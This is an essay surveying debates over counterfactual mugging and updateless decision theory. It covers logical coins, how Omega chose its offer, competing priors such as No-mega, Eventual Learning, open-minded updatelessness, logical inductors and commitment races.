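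As in Omega's offer, the agent loses $100 on the asking outcome if it pays and nothing if it refuses. On the reward outcome, it gets $10,000 if there is a medium proof of the statement "if this were the asking outcome, the agent would pay", and nothing otherwise. The agent looks for short proofs of the payoff a given act yields on each outcome. It adds the two payoffs, which amounts to treating the outcomes as equally likely, and performs the act with the highest total it has found.

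If the agent pays, the predictor can simulate it and prove that it pays. It follows that the agent would pay on the asking outcome, so the predictor has the medium proof it needs. The agent's payoffs are therefore −$100 and $10,000, for a total of $9,900, and the agent can find a short proof of this.

Refusing could beat $9,900 only if the agent got the $10,000 on the reward outcome without paying on the asking outcome. That would require a medium proof that the agent pays on the asking outcome. But if the agent in fact refuses, there is also a medium proof that it refuses. Together, the two would prove in a medium number of steps that the coin did not land on the asking outcome. That is impossible, because settling the coin takes a long proof. So the agent finds nothing better than $9,900, and it pays.

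cousin_it then explained a flaw in this apparent success for updateless choice. The last step relies on the coin being hard, which people studying the model have stipulated but the agent doesn't know. As far as the agent can prove, there might be a medium proof that this is the reward outcome. Such a proof would make the conditional "if this were the asking outcome, the agent would pay" true of every agent, because the conditional's first half would be false, and the predictor would reward payers and refusers alike. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove at least that no medium proof leads to a contradiction, which it can't do with short proofs.

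The agent can therefore prove what it gets by paying but not what it gets by refusing, so it pays. The same reasoning suggests that it would pay even if the reward were only $50. Its total would then be −$50, but it would have no proven total for the alternative to compare this with. If the agent would accept that bad bet too, its decision to pay in the original problem does little to explain why the original bet is worth accepting.

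Demski replied that an agent doesn't need a proof that the coin is hard. It could make an informed guess, based on experience with similar problems or on cryptographers' assumptions about which calculations are difficult. If it couldn't guess, it would be right to take seriously the chance that the coin was easy. Let e be the probability that, on the reward outcome, the predictor can settle the coin and so rewards everybody. A payer can expect $4,950, and a refuser can expect $5,000e. Paying is better as long as e is below 0.99, so a guess is enough if it makes the agent more than 1% confident that the coin is hard.

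That answers the particular flaw cousin_it found, but it replaces proofs with probabilities about mathematics, which need their own theory. Demski accepted that an agent using logical induction, a method for assigning such probabilities, might quickly become confident that a coin was hard. The agent could then think for a short, fixed time, choose a successor program, and run it. Demski still worried that a program chosen after too little thought might be very bad.

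### How Omega chose the fact

Someone who comes across a mathematical claim by chance can reasonably give it even odds, but doing so can be foolish if the claim comes from Omega. In the original problem, Omega decides to play before the coin lands. With a mathematical coin, it could look up many facts first and then base its offer on one that lets it ask for money. An agent that treated each of these facts as a fair coin would lose $100 every time.

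Let a be the probability, before Omega has chosen a fact, that it will choose one on which it asks for money. Being a payer is worth

10,000(1 − a) − 100a

dollars, which is positive as long as a is below about 0.99. An Omega that searches for false statements and promises rewards if they are true has an a of one. You should then refuse, even if you can't tell the false statements from true ones yourself. If you are unsure which kind of Omega you have met, and think it is fair with probability f and otherwise a searcher, being a payer is worth 4,950f − 100(1 − f). You should pay when f is above about 2%.

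In the discussion beneath *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a commenter applied this to an absurd offer from an Omega that would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4 and now wants $1. The commenter first suggested judging the bet by modelling how Omega picked the fact, rather than by trying to imagine not knowing the second prime. Demski objected to adopting Omega's beliefs. He argued that if Omega thinks some world is likely and you have always thought it incredibly unlikely, Omega's opinion is no reason to give up $10 in this world for $1 million in that one. He called an Omega that makes such offers a cheapskate not worth dealing with.

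Both came to accept that Omega's method matters. Demski allowed that you might pay even on a contradiction, "P and not P", if you knew that Omega had chosen it by a process equally likely to pick a true sentence. You would know the sentence was false, but your policy would do well on average over all the sentences Omega might have picked. The objection about trivial facts also depends on Omega's method. When Omega asks for money because 0 is even, we assume that it knew this in advance and was never going to pay anyone. If it had drawn a whole number at random and got 0, the offer would be as good as one based on a coin.

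Carlsmith's doubt about who picked the digit also matters here, because the digit's position could itself be chosen at random. A commenter on Dai's problem suggests that Omega could use a quantum coin to select a number N between 1 and 84 and then look up the Nth digit of pi. The digits of pi are the same in every branch, but N varies, so Omega finds an odd digit in some branches and an even one in others. People in other branches then receive the reward, and someone who follows EDT and cares about all branches has the same reason to pay as with a quantum coin. Nesov observed in 2009 that the mathematical version is a perfect analogy to a coin toss if the position of the digit is random.

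If Omega picks the digit at random, the offer is fair, but the mathematics becomes unimportant because Omega could have picked a different digit that led to the reward. To keep the reward strictly impossible, we have to suppose that Omega would have used the same digit whatever happened. One commenter argued that we would then need to know where this Omega came from, since whoever built it may have chosen the digit with the answer in mind. If nobody did, the even odds come only from the agent's earlier ignorance of that digit.

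Cousin_it tried to defend paying in this case by arguing that about half of all such digits are odd, so an agent that considers all the Omegas it might have met should pay every one of them. He admitted that this was cheating. Nesov agreed, because the agent would then be cooperating with people who face other Omegas rather than with its own impossible counterpart. Nesov's remedy was to restate the problem to include those other offers explicitly.

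In a large enough universe, the other offers may be real. Another commenter applied this to Dai's problem, reasoning that there are presumably many universes in which paperclips and staples have swapped places. If maximizers everywhere hand over control, there will be far more of both. But the same commenter pointed out that this answer fails if the maximizer values something tied to the digit itself, such as pieces of paper that correctly state that the millionth digit of pi is even. No swap anywhere in the universe could produce one of these, so an agent that gives up control for their sake can justify it only by its earlier ignorance of the digit.

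## Which prior to hold, and for how long

Updateless choice recommends paying only if the prior gives the reward outcome some chance. In Nesov's problem that chance is one half, the probability of the coin toss, and it is easy to overlook whose probability this is and when they held it. Both matter once the offer is a little more realistic.

### Where the one half comes from

A short post from 2009, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, addresses people who would already pay Omega. It replaces the coin with an urn containing one marble, either red or blue. Omega looks inside and, if the marble is blue, asks you for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units, provided you would have paid on blue. You have spent years trying to find out the colour, and your estimate has gone up and down. Other people have been running a prediction market on the same question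 without your knowledge, and Omega now shows you a graph of its prices. Which probability should you use?

The stakes are equal, so paying is the better policy exactly when the probability of red is above one half. Suppose your estimate was 60% at the age of twenty, 45% at thirty and 55% last week, while the market estimate settled at 40%. Paying is then the better policy on your first and last estimates, but not on the other two figures. With Omega's usual sums, all four would favour paying, because the probability only has to be above 1/101.

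Using the probability you have now amounts to updating and refusing, because Omega has just told you that the marble is blue, so the probability of red is zero. One reader nevertheless thought this was the obvious choice, since your current probability already reflects your old estimates and the market. Another replied that the calculation needs the probability of red given only part of what you know, and that it is hard to say which part. The same reader pointed out that hindsight bias creates this problem in courts too, where a judge deciding how likely an accident seemed beforehand has to set aside the fact that it happened. The judge can at least ask what a careful person knew the day before, but in counterfactual mugging there may be no such earlier time to consider.

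Carlsmith raises this difficulty for every case in which people accept a sure loss for the sake of a policy. The policy is best from some earlier position, and he asks why that position should be the one that counts. You could rewind your beliefs to the moment before you learned the result, to your childhood, or to before you were born. As a child you may have been ignorant, or followed a religion you now reject, so it is hard to see why those beliefs should bind you. If you rewind further, you have to ask whether you would still know that 2 + 2 is not 5.

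He adds that perhaps nobody ever had the state of knowledge needed to choose updatelessly. Someone whom Omega asks for money learns about the offer and the coin's result at the same time. The choice requires an adult's understanding of Omega combined with ignorance of the result, and none of their past selves had both.

Carlsmith doesn't think the certain loss is a decisive reason to refuse to pay. He worries more about what else a view that accepts such losses would recommend. Judged from an early enough point in time, perhaps the best policy for Parfit's hitchhiker is to turn down even a free lift, so that their younger self has a reason to stay out of the desert. Someone who no longer rules out acts that are sure to leave them worse off has no obvious way to reject such policies.

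Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), which concerns updateless decision theory (UDT), points out that we usually write the prior ourselves. We read that the coin landed tails, then construct a prior in which heads had an even chance. We could avoid ambiguity about which prior to use by making it part of the problem, but outside thought experiments nobody gives us a prior, so we need to know what makes one correct.

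Accuracy alone can't settle which prior to hold. The coin did land tails, so the most accurate prior gives tails a probability of one, which makes refusing the better choice. Demski concludes that supporters of updateless choice need another standard for priors. He would call a toss fair if it belongs naturally to a sequence of tosses where the frequency of heads seems to settle at about half and a reasoner with limited intelligence can find no other pattern to exploit. This standard works well for coins but less well for the urn, because someone put a single marble in it once, and that event has no obvious sequence to belong to.

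### An Omega for people who refuse

Even if everyone agrees that the coin gets probability one half, the prior has to cover more than the coin. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a second honest predictor, No-mega, who asks for nothing. No-mega works out whether you would have paid Omega $100 if you had met Omega instead and it had asked. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

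Suppose you are about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega, who will toss a fair coin and make the usual offer. Being a payer is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars, and being a refuser is worth 10,000 × p. Paying is the better policy when

4,950 × (1 − p) > 10,000 × p,

that is, when p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33.

| Probability of No-mega | Worth of being a payer | Worth of being a refuser |
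|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,950 | $0 |
| 0.1 | $4,455 | $1,000 |
| 0.33 | $3,317 | $3,300 |
| 0.5 | $2,475 | $5,000 |

Someone who thinks the two predictors are equally likely should therefore refuse to pay. Only their relative probability matters, so this holds even if both are extremely unlikely. Paying is better if No-mega is less than 0.495 times as likely as Omega.

Ignoring No-mega once Omega appears, as another reader suggested, is a form of updating. No-mega's reward depends on what you would do on meeting Omega, just as the reward on heads depends on what you would do on tails. Someone who ignores No-mega because it didn't turn up has no good reason to give weight to heads after the coin lands tails.

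A better defence adds a third predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who would pay Omega. If it is as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out, leaving Omega's $4,950 as the reason to pay. The reader who proposed this extended it to all mind-readers by pairing each with an opposite that rewards what the other punishes. Omega's opposite would have to lie, and we are supposed to trust Omega, so the opposite is less likely and you should still pay. A critic replied that if honest predictors are more common than liars, some of the other pairs may be unbalanced too. The reader admitted that he couldn't show that small imbalances never matter when the stakes are high. For example, if No-mega offered $10 million, you should refuse Omega even if No-mega were only about 1/2,000 as likely as Omega.

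Nesov answered that the absence of No-megas is part of the thought experiment. For a real encounter to match it, Omega would have to convince you that No-mega appears in hardly any of the worlds your prior gives weight to, not just that it doesn't exist in this one. This preserves the verdict in the thought experiment, but it means that no ordinary observation could show a person that they should pay. According to a reader who pressed him on this, Nesov admitted that he didn't know what he would do if he really met Omega.

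Demski gives an example in which the interference comes from another planet. Your prior gave you an even chance of being born on Earth or in Lizard World, whose inhabitants greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If Omega was certain to make you its usual offer if you were born on Earth, the best policy by this prior is to update, and so to refuse, whenever the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950. Under that policy you will still refuse after a lifetime on Earth, even though you have known for decades that you will never meet the lizards.

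Nobody starts with that prior. Agents who have to find out what kind of world they are in need broad priors, which include many strange worlds. Solomonoff's prior, a standard idealisation, gives some probability to every world that a computer could simulate. People who say that an updateless agent pays Omega assume that none of those worlds contains a large enough reward for refusing. Demski thinks this assumption is implausible. An agent that never updates may in effect never learn which decision problem it faces, and then it can hardly be said to solve counterfactual mugging.

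### Paying again for the same toss

In Demski's other example, the prior is still simple, but Omega repeats the offer. You pay Omega $100. A week later it returns, asks for another $100 on the same coin toss, and says it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have visited just as often and given you $10,000 for each week you would have paid on tails.

If your prior is fixed, each visit is as good a bet as the last. Before the coin is flipped, a policy of paying for n weeks has an expected value of $4,950 × n, so you should pay every time if each extra dollar is worth the same to you. By the hundredth week, you have paid $10,000 because of one coin flip whose result you have known for nearly two years. Demski suspects that many people who would pay at first will feel foolish by then, and that the others may feel that way if Omega uses a digit of pi instead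 of a coin.

The feeling of foolishness isn't an argument. Someone who thinks the first payment is right can reasonably ask what has changed, since the coin was just as certain to have landed tails in the first week. People may also be reacting to the amount of money, because few can lose $100 a week without noticing. Demski stipulates that you can afford it, but we may not take that into account when we judge the case by intuition. The example does show that, under a fixed prior, a single payment and an endless series of them are either both right or both wrong. Anyone who wants to pay at first and later stop has to let the prior change.

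Demski describes one way to do this, which he calls Eventual Learning. Let Pₛ be the original prior updated on everything observed up to time s. At time t, the agent chooses the policy that is best according to Pₛ with s = f(t), where f(t) grows without limit but may lag behind t. If f(t) = t, the agent is an ordinary updater.

If Omega tossed its coin just before the first visit, an agent with a lag of a year pays for about 52 weeks, losing $5,200, and then refuses. On heads, the same policy would have earned it $520,000. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent pays every time it loses, because none of the coins is a year old when Omega asks. The agent also stops trying to please the lizards after its first year on Earth.

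But the agent with a lag has the fault that updateless choice was meant to remove, because in week one it would prefer to guarantee that it keeps paying in week 53. Demski has an imaginary critic raise this objection and say that an updateless agent sacrifices something in the actual world only when it has good reason to. In 2024 Demski could answer that nobody had proved that updateless agents avoid modifying themselves. The proofs that Demski and colleagues sketched the following year weaken that answer, although they cover only agents that evaluate everything by one prior and never evaluate whether that prior is right.

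In his other answer, Demski questions the prior itself. He imagines that we know exactly what humans value and can build an updateless AI to pursue it, leaving only its prior to choose. The critic suggests giving it our own. But suppose we have narrowed our prior down to two candidates, and the AI will be able to tell which is right but we can't. If it never updates on this, it may go on making terrible sacrifices for worlds that have significant probability only under the wrong prior. We would want it to learn which prior is ours. Demski thinks we are in the same position as the AI, because we are still working out which prior we ought to use.

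The critic replies that an agent can't prefer another set of probabilities to its own, because if it did, it would already have adopted them. Demski points out that this holds only for probabilities the agent can write out in full. Alice can expect Bob's opinions to be better than hers without knowing what they are, perhaps because he has seen more of the evidence. She can trust her own future opinions in the same way.

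This is a good reason to change your prior when you learn that it was bad, but it doesn't explain why you should stop paying Omega after a year. The coin was fair, and you have no more reason to doubt that after a year than before. To justify stopping, you have to update on the result of a toss whose prior probability you still think was correct. Demski offers Eventual Learning mainly to show how badly an agent can fail to learn, and doesn't insist that rationality requires it.

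He also considers treating the two outcomes as parties to a bargain. An ordinary prior adds up their gains, whereas a bargain can limit how much one party gains at the other's expense. In his example, you start with $500 and Omega will visit five times. You choose the number of payments that maximizes the product of your final wealth on heads and your final wealth on tails. The products are his, and the averages were added for comparison.

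| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | $25,250 |

Someone who maximises the average pays all five times, while someone who maximises the product pays twice. Paying twice matches the intuition that you should pay sometimes but not for ever, but it doesn't require a bargain or a changing prior. At even odds, maximising the product is the same as maximising the average logarithm of wealth, and economists often use the logarithm to represent how money matters less to people who have more of it. A cautious person with a fixed prior would therefore also pay twice.

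The example also assumes that both parties would be left with nothing if they failed to agree. If each could keep the $500, the party on tails would lose money by making any payment, so it wouldn't agree to one. Demski accepts that the party on heads has nothing to offer in return, so he has to imagine the payments as part of some wider deal between hypotheses. He hopes that such a deal would also let an agent ignore Lizard World as too greedy, but says that the details need working out.

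He continued to work on the question in *Geometric UDT* (November 2025). LessWrong's page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) lists it alongside the earlier posts and describes their shared aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

### Becoming aware of something new

Macé, Clifton and a co-author (2023) proposed an open-minded version in *Open-minded updatelessness*, partly out of concern that advanced AI systems might commit themselves before they had thought of everything important. Failing to think of a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. Someone who hasn't heard of a rule in a board game hasn't given it any probability, high or low, so they have none to update when they discover it.

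When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have started with had it been aware of that possibility. It then follows the best policy still open to it, judged by the revised prior, without conditioning that prior on what it has seen. A closed-minded agent sticks to its original plan.

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The other driver is a perfect predictor and moves first. It swerves if Alice would dare whatever it does, and dares if she would swerve on seeing it dare. For illustration, suppose Alice scores 1 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 in a crash. She has considered only opponents who predict her, so she plans to dare.

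The other driver dares. It now occurs to Alice that some drivers are reckless and dare no matter what she would do. Suppose she decides that she should have thought 30% of drivers were like this.

| Alice's policy if the other driver dares | Against a predictor | Against a reckless driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 1 | −10 | −2.3 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice swerves if she is open-minded and crashes if she is closed-minded. But being open-minded doesn't make her an updater. If she decided that only 10% of drivers were reckless, daring would be worth −0.1 on average, which is better than the −1 from swerving. She would then dare and crash, even though she could work out that this driver must be reckless because a predictor who knew her policy would have swerved.

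Now suppose a predictor knows Alice will think of reckless drivers as soon as she sees somebody dare. If she would respond by swerving, the predictor exploits her by daring, and she scores −1. It would have swerved if she were closed-minded. She could prevent this by refusing to reconsider, but then she would crash into every reckless driver, and by her revised prior the crashes would lower her expected score more than the exploitation does. So no policy in this game is both best in advance and safe from exploitation.

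Macé and colleagues prefer the policy that is best in advance. They argue that if Alice had known about reckless drivers from the start, she would have chosen to swerve, and predictors would have taken the same advantage of her. A reader objected that people could then behave recklessly on purpose to change observers' priors. The reply was that others can gain only by making you aware of things you would have wanted to consider anyway. This seems right as long as you give each new possibility the weight it deserves, which may be difficult when somebody has just frightened you by demonstrating it.

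An open-minded person would still pay Omega even if they had never imagined such an offer. They would have to extend their prior to include it, but the revised prior would give the coin even odds. Seeing tails is ordinary evidence, so it doesn't change that prior.

Hearing about No-mega is different, because it makes them aware of something new. Under reverse Bayesianism, a popular proposal, becoming aware of a new possibility shouldn't change the relative probabilities of the old ones, so heads and tails would remain equally likely. But the proposal doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and you should pay only if No-mega gets less than about a third. The principle of indifference would give No-mega and Omega equal probability, so you would refuse. Macé and colleagues give an example of an agent using that principle, but they call the example unrealistic.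 They also list the principle among those that might be a useful starting point, but leave open how to set priors.

Their version also gives no obvious reason to stop paying for the same toss. Once Omega has said it will return every week, the hundredth visit raises no possibility you hadn't already considered. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of them explains that the prior may also change through philosophical reflection on how to set priors. Someone might decide that a reasonable prior wouldn't support endless sacrifices for one coin, but they would need a reason that didn't just come from wanting to keep the money.

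### How long to think about a logical coin

When Omega uses a mathematical fact, thinking alone changes an agent's prior. This happens in a logical inductor, the best-known method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, which works like a market. A theorem-prover gradually adds to a list of proved statements, while a growing collection of computer programs trade shares in claims. A share in "the millionth digit of pi is even" is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the probability the inductor assigns to the claim. The inductor sets prices so that no program with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

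Suppose the market kept charging 80 cents for shares in distant digits being even. A program could keep selling those shares and profit as the theorem-prover settled the digits, so the price has to move towards 50 cents. This can happen long before anyone can calculate those digits. Once a program can calculate a particular digit in time to trade on it, the price of that digit's share should go close to zero or $1.

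An agent that relies on an inductor has to decide how long to let the market run before it chooses a policy. If it stops too early, few programs will have corrected the prices, and the agent may badly misjudge both the digit and what Omega would predict. If it waits too long, the price reveals the digit and the agent refuses to pay. *Two Types of Updatelessness* describes this trade-off for tests of whether a number is prime.

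For Omega's usual offer, the agent will pay as long as the price of the reward outcome is above about one cent, so it can see a lot of evidence against that outcome and still pay. If Omega asks for $100 and offers $101, the price has to be above 49.75 cents, so almost any evidence against the reward outcome will make the agent refuse. An agent that doesn't know which offers to expect can't find a stopping time that suits them all. If it stops before it can calculate an easy digit, it won't have learned anything useful about harder questions either.

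In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, Alex Appel considers a mugging in which Omega asks for $1 if a distant binary digit is 0, and gives $2 if it is 1, provided the agent would have paid had it been 0. Appel asks what happens if the inductor has run for so long that it already knows the digit. If the inductor is almost sure that the digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth nearly $2, so the agent adopts it. If it is almost sure that the digit is 0, the policy is worth about −$1, so the agent plans to refuse. The agent therefore gets the reward whenever there is one and never loses a dollar.

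This depends on Omega predicting what the agent would do if asked for money while still believing that the digit was 1. Omega could also alter the agent's calculation of the digit, as in Nesov's version, but Appel doubts that there is a clean way to do so, because the programs in the market calculate digits in so many ways. Some use encryption, some estimate by random sampling, and some check themselves for tampering. To fool them all, Omega would have to keep changing related facts until it had changed all of mathematics. If it altered only some calculations, the reward would depend on which ones it recognised, which Appel considers unfair. Appel thinks such problems are more about controlling the predictor's computation than about caring for impossible worlds.

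Appel also works out when it is safe to learn more before choosing. Omega asks for $1 if a random bit is 0, and gives $2 if it is 1 and you would have paid. You may first look at a hint, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the bit 75% of the time. If you ignore the hint and always pay, you can expect

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

If the hint is 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1, or $1.25. If the hint is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1, or −$0.25, so it is better to refuse and get nothing. Looking at the hint therefore raises your average to 62.5 cents.

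The calculation assumes that the hint stays the same when Omega considers what you would do on the other outcome. If a piece of information stays fixed in this way, learning it before you choose a policy can't lower your expected gain. The proof is the usual one that free information never hurts, with policies in place of acts. The resulting rule is to update on everything the predictor holds fixed before choosing a policy.

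This partly answers Carlsmith's question. You don't have to go back to the prior you had as a child to decide about Omega, because most of what you have learned since then would be the same on heads and tails, and you need to set aside only what differs. But the rule doesn't remove the problem of No-mega, whose reward depends on what you would do after learning that Omega had come instead. The rule is also hard to apply to a digit of pi until someone specifies which other mathematical facts Omega holds fixed.

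### Whether commitment and learning can be reconciled

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical coins, doubts that any simple rule can determine what to update on. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he argues that every piece of information involves a trade-off. Knowing the trillionth digit of pi might help you answer a television quiz question. But if the digit influences all your later choices, you lose the rewards Omega would have given you for ignoring it.

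If you could foresee both situations, you could plan to use the digit on television and ignore it when Omega came. An agent that chooses which program to run can do something similar when it knows which bets it will face. Soto argues that people rarely know in advance all the situations in which a fact will matter, or even which facts they might learn.

Soto argues that if you learn everything and decide afterwards which parts to use, that decision will depend on what you learned. You could prevent this by fixing the method beforehand, but then you would have committed yourself without the information.

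The trade-off becomes more serious when several agents try to predict one another. In chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if the other drives straight, gives the other a reason to drive straight. Each driver therefore wants to commit to driving straight before learning anything about the other. Even thinking about what the other is likely to do counts as learning, so a driver may be tempted to commit after almost no thought. If both commit this way because they expect the other to swerve, they crash. Demski and others call this a commitment race.

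In a comment on Soto's post, Yudkowsky argues that updateless agents don't fear information. They respond to what they learn as their past selves would have wanted, so learning the result of a toss doesn't tempt them to break their policy. He thinks a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant unless somebody harms their own interests to punish it for what it knows.

Yudkowsky is right about an agent that has already compared every policy. It can watch the coin land, or calculate any digit, and still pay. Soto's argument concerns agents that haven't finished comparing policies and must learn more to do it well. In his reply, he agrees that updateless choice is exactly what you need if you have a prior and only want the best expected result under it. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they could get stuck with bad priors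 and fail to coordinate.

Soto compares such agents to gamblers who always maximise their expected winnings, and so do extremely well in a few cases but go broke in most others. Gamblers who stake a cautious share of their wealth tend to last longer. He adds that the comparison may be misleading, since agents that update could lose most of what they have to others who exploit them. Both risks matter to someone choosing a lifelong way of making decisions, but they matter little for a single payment of $100.

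A reviewer of Demski's post accepts that nobody can both keep a prior forever and learn everything. The reviewer suggests choosing by the prior where physical facts are concerned, but learning mathematical facts and acting on them. On this view, you would apparently pay when Omega uses an ordinary or quantum coin, but eventually refuse when it uses a digit you can calculate. The reviewer hopes to derive something like Eventual Learning from this view but hasn't yet proved that it follows.

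The proposal needs a clear boundary between the two kinds of fact, and a reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* doubts that there is one. In Nesov's example of a deterministic coin, someone who knew exactly how the coin left Omega's thumb could calculate that it would land tails, and would learn only mathematics from the calculation. Someone who watched the coin land would learn the same thing by looking. If, under the proposal, the person who looked should pay and the person who calculated should refuse, then the choice depends on how they found out.
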